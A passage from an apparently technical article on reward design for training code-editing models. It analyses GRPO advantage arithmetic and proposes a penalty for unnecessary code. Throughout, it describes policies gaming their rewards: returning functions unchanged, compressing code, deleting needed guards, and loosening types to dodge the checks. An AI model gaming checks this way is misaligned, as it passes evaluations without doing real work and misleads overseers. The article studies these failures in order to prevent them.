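$$r = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D/D_{\text{dev}}} \times (0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}})$$

Here b is 1 if the code builds, p_old is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and p_new is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

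Suppose the developer changed 99 characters on 4 lines, so D_dev is 500. A fully correct edit of the same size earns 0.75. A fully correct edit that changes 199 characters on 9 lines has a magnitude of 2,000 and earns 0.43. Returning the function unchanged scores almost 1 for similarity. If the unchanged code builds and passes its old tests, the second factor is 0.6, so the reward is about 0.6. Leaving the function unchanged can therefore earn more than a correct edit with just over twice the developer's magnitude.

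Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, which made the largest edits of the five models in their study, on 355 tasks. In the next table, an edit size of 0 means the smallest edit that any compared model made to the same function, and 1 means the largest. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

| Who wrote the code | Edit size, all tasks | Edit size, both versions pass | Tasks passing all tests |
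|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.31 → 0.22 | 16.9% → 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 16.2% → 18.4% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 20.0% → 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.34 → 0.25 | 12.4% → 20.9% |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 0.47 → 0.21 | too few tasks | 24.1% → 20.3% |

Average edit size fell by more than half across all tasks, but that figure includes edits that don't work. On tasks where both versions pass, it fell by a quarter to two fifths, which is a better estimate of how much unneeded editing disappeared. Success rates rose on other models' code but fell by three tasks out of 79 on the model's own code. A strict prompt listing what to leave alone had no consistent effect on edit size.

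After training, the policy returned the function unchanged in 19.9% of cases. Zhong and colleagues think this happens when it fails to find the right edit. The reward encourages unchanged output when no attempt in a group passes a new test. Attempts that build and keep the old tests passing are then separated only by their similarity to the original function, so an unchanged function scores highest. The incentive is limited because unchanged code built in only 19% to 37% of cases where the rest of the project had changed, depending on who had written the code.

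The trained policy also made too few changes when a new name had to replace an old one throughout a function. In one case it kept an outdated return type that the base model had correctly replaced.

### When every answer passes

In Ke and colleagues' Python experiments, a penalty of at most 0.05 raised the share of minimal repairs from 47.4% to 81.6%. Raising the maximum penalty, β, to 0.25 had no greater effect (77.9%). GRPO's arithmetic explains why such a small penalty can have a large effect.

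Suppose every answer in a group passes, and answer i earns 1 − λp_i, where p_i measures its unnecessary code and λ is the weight of the penalty. The mean reward is 1 − λ·mean(p), and the standard deviation is λ·std(p). The advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{(1-\lambda p_i) - (1-\lambda\,\text{mean}(p))}{\lambda\,\text{std}(p)} = -\frac{p_i - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{std}(p)}$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the penalty weight λ when every repair in the group passes. If three of four passing repairs are minimal and the fourth has one extra token, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 whether λ is 1 or 0.001, the same as if it had failed its tests.

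When a group contains both passing and failing answers, the difference between them dominates the standard deviation, so a small penalty has little influence. But groups in which every answer passes become more common as the policy improves. Under basic GRPO, these groups produce no update because the tests don't distinguish between their answers. With any penalty, however small, they produce full-sized updates, so late in training much of the learning can come from the penalty.

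*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for secondary rewards in general, with two qualifications. First, the small constant that implementations add to the denominator gives λ some influence again when the differences are tiny enough. Second, clipping and the drift penalty affect the size of an update as well as the advantage.

Penalising the length of failing answers creates the same problem in groups where every answer fails, and it teaches the policy to write short failing answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) therefore penalises the length of correct answers only. (According to its proof, the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge, but no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G−1), which is about 2.65 for eight answers.) In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a small extra reward at every step dominated the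 advantages when all attempts failed, and the agents' training collapsed.

The simplest remedy is not to divide by the group's standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. *Learning When to Think* (2026) omits the division to stop tiny differences in length from becoming full-sized advantages. Chambon and colleagues omit it partly because a single fluctuation in measured running time could be magnified in the same way. *TRiMS* (2026) instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A tolerance band ignores small excesses, and a cap limits the penalty for large ones.

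The next table gives the advantage of the fourth attempt in a group of four under each of these remedies, when the other three are minimal repairs. The calculations use a weight of 0.1, a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and an assumed standard deviation of 0.4 for the batch.

| Method | Excess of 0.04 | Excess of 0.40 | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
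| Penalty capped at an excess of 0.3 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Band of 0.05 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| No division | −0.003 | −0.03 | −0.75 |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | −0.008 | −0.08 | −1.88 |
| Band of 0.05, no division | 0 | −0.03 | −0.75 |

Capping the penalty keeps the score of a working repair above that of a failure, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the division rescales any remaining difference. A band helps only while every answer stays inside it. Without the division, the weight matters again, so the designer has to choose it properly. In this example, a weight of 0.1 is probably too small to change much.

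The division isn't always harmful. Ke and colleagues kept it and got the best repairs in their comparison, on tasks with thorough tests and a clear minimal answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy but made little difference when they were sparse and exact. A count of unnecessary statements is a noisy reward, since it depends on which tests exist and which deletions the search tries first.

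### A penalty without a reference patch

When a policy writes a new function, it has no original to stay close to and often no developer's version to compare with. Another penalty could be based on the detection methods from the previous section. No published training run appears to have used the design that follows. The closest precedents are the penalty on unused variables that Jain and colleagues used, and the unused-code reports in Robeyns and Aitchison's quality score. Neither involved deleting code to see whether the program still worked.

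1. Run the tests. If any test fails, the reward is 0 and the scoring stops.
2. Collect the type checker's reports of unreachable branches, comparisons with only one possible result and needless casts, counting only code that the policy added.
3. Go through the other added statements in a fixed order, leaving out comments and descriptions. Delete each one and rerun the tests and the type checker. Make the deletion permanent if the tests pass, no new type errors appear, and the tests had run every deleted line.
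4. Let n be the number of pieces found in steps 2 and 3. The reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.1 \times \min(5,\ \max(0,\ n-1))$$

The first unnecessary piece of code carries no penalty, and each further piece lowers the reward by 0.1. A working program always receives a reward of at least 0.5. The formula counts unnecessary pieces without dividing by program length, since dividing would reward padding. The trainer should subtract the group's mean reward from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

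For the 15-line `order_total`, step 2 flags the check for `None` and step 3 flags the unused `currency`, so n is 2 and the reward is 0.9. The coverage rule in step 3 keeps the check on `quantity` from being flagged, but also the useless `TypeError` handler. Missing the handler seems acceptable, since leaving it unpenalised doesn't change the policy, whereas penalising a necessary check would train the policy to omit such checks.

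The function has about a dozen statements, so scoring a group of eight such programs takes up to about a hundred test runs. That is feasible for short unit tests, but not for a project whose tests take ten minutes.

### What a policy may stop writing

Rewarding shorter or faster code can lead models to remove code that people need. Chambon and colleagues report that their models, when trained for speed, learned to strip out class wrappers, method dispatch and unused interface structure. That structure is unnecessary in a contest program that no other code calls, but in a shared project other code may depend on the class, and tests of a single function won't show this. A trainer can protect such structure by including the calling code in the checks, or by requiring specific public names and signatures in the task.

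*Compressed code* is a predicted side effect. If the penalty counts lines, the policy can join them, and if it counts characters, it can shorten the names. Counting tokens or statements prevents both tricks but still favours dense expressions:

```python
def order_total(prices: list[int], quantity: int) -> int:
    return [sum(prices) * quantity][quantity < 1]
```

This version has a single statement and also rejects a quantity of zero. Python uses the result of `quantity < 1` as index 0 or 1 in a one-element list, so an invalid quantity raises a list index error. The deletion test removes nothing. In the repair experiments, the edit penalty lowered added complexity, so compression doesn't seem to have been a problem there, but a one-token repair leaves little to compress. For new code, the developer could have people compare the readability of programs the model wrote before and after training.

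*The loss of needed guards* is more serious, and the design above only partly prevents it. Its coverage rule protects a check whose error line never runs, but many guards fit on one line:

```python
assert quantity >= 1
```

Every test runs this line, but every test also passes without it, so the search deletes it and the policy is penalised for writing it. The same applies to `max(quantity, 0)` or a default value for a missing dictionary entry. Exempting `assert` statements would protect some of these guards, but the policy could then avoid the penalty for useless checks by writing them as `assert` statements. A better remedy is to add tests that require the right error for bad values. The developer should also keep some of these tests out of the reward and run them before and after training. A fall in their pass rate would show that the policy was removing useful guards as well as unnecessary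 code.

A policy can also keep an unnecessary guard and *change the types so that it counts as necessary*:

```python
def order_total(prices: list[int] | None, quantity: int) -> int:
    if prices is None:
        return 0
```

The parameter may now be `None`, so the type checker no longer reports the guard. No test runs the `return 0`, so the deletion search does not remove it either. Nobody has reported this behaviour in training, but a policy could easily find it by chance. Leaving the guard out would earn the same reward, so the policy will probably learn whichever version it writes more often early in training. A model that already tends to add guards may find the looser type first.

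If the task fixes the signatures, the policy can't loosen the main function's types to justify a guard, but it can still do this in helper functions that it adds. The trainer can apply the deletion test to the helpers' types too, by removing `| None` from each new hint and running the type checker on all the callers. If no caller passes a value that might be `None`, the looser type is unnecessary, and so is the guard that depends on it.
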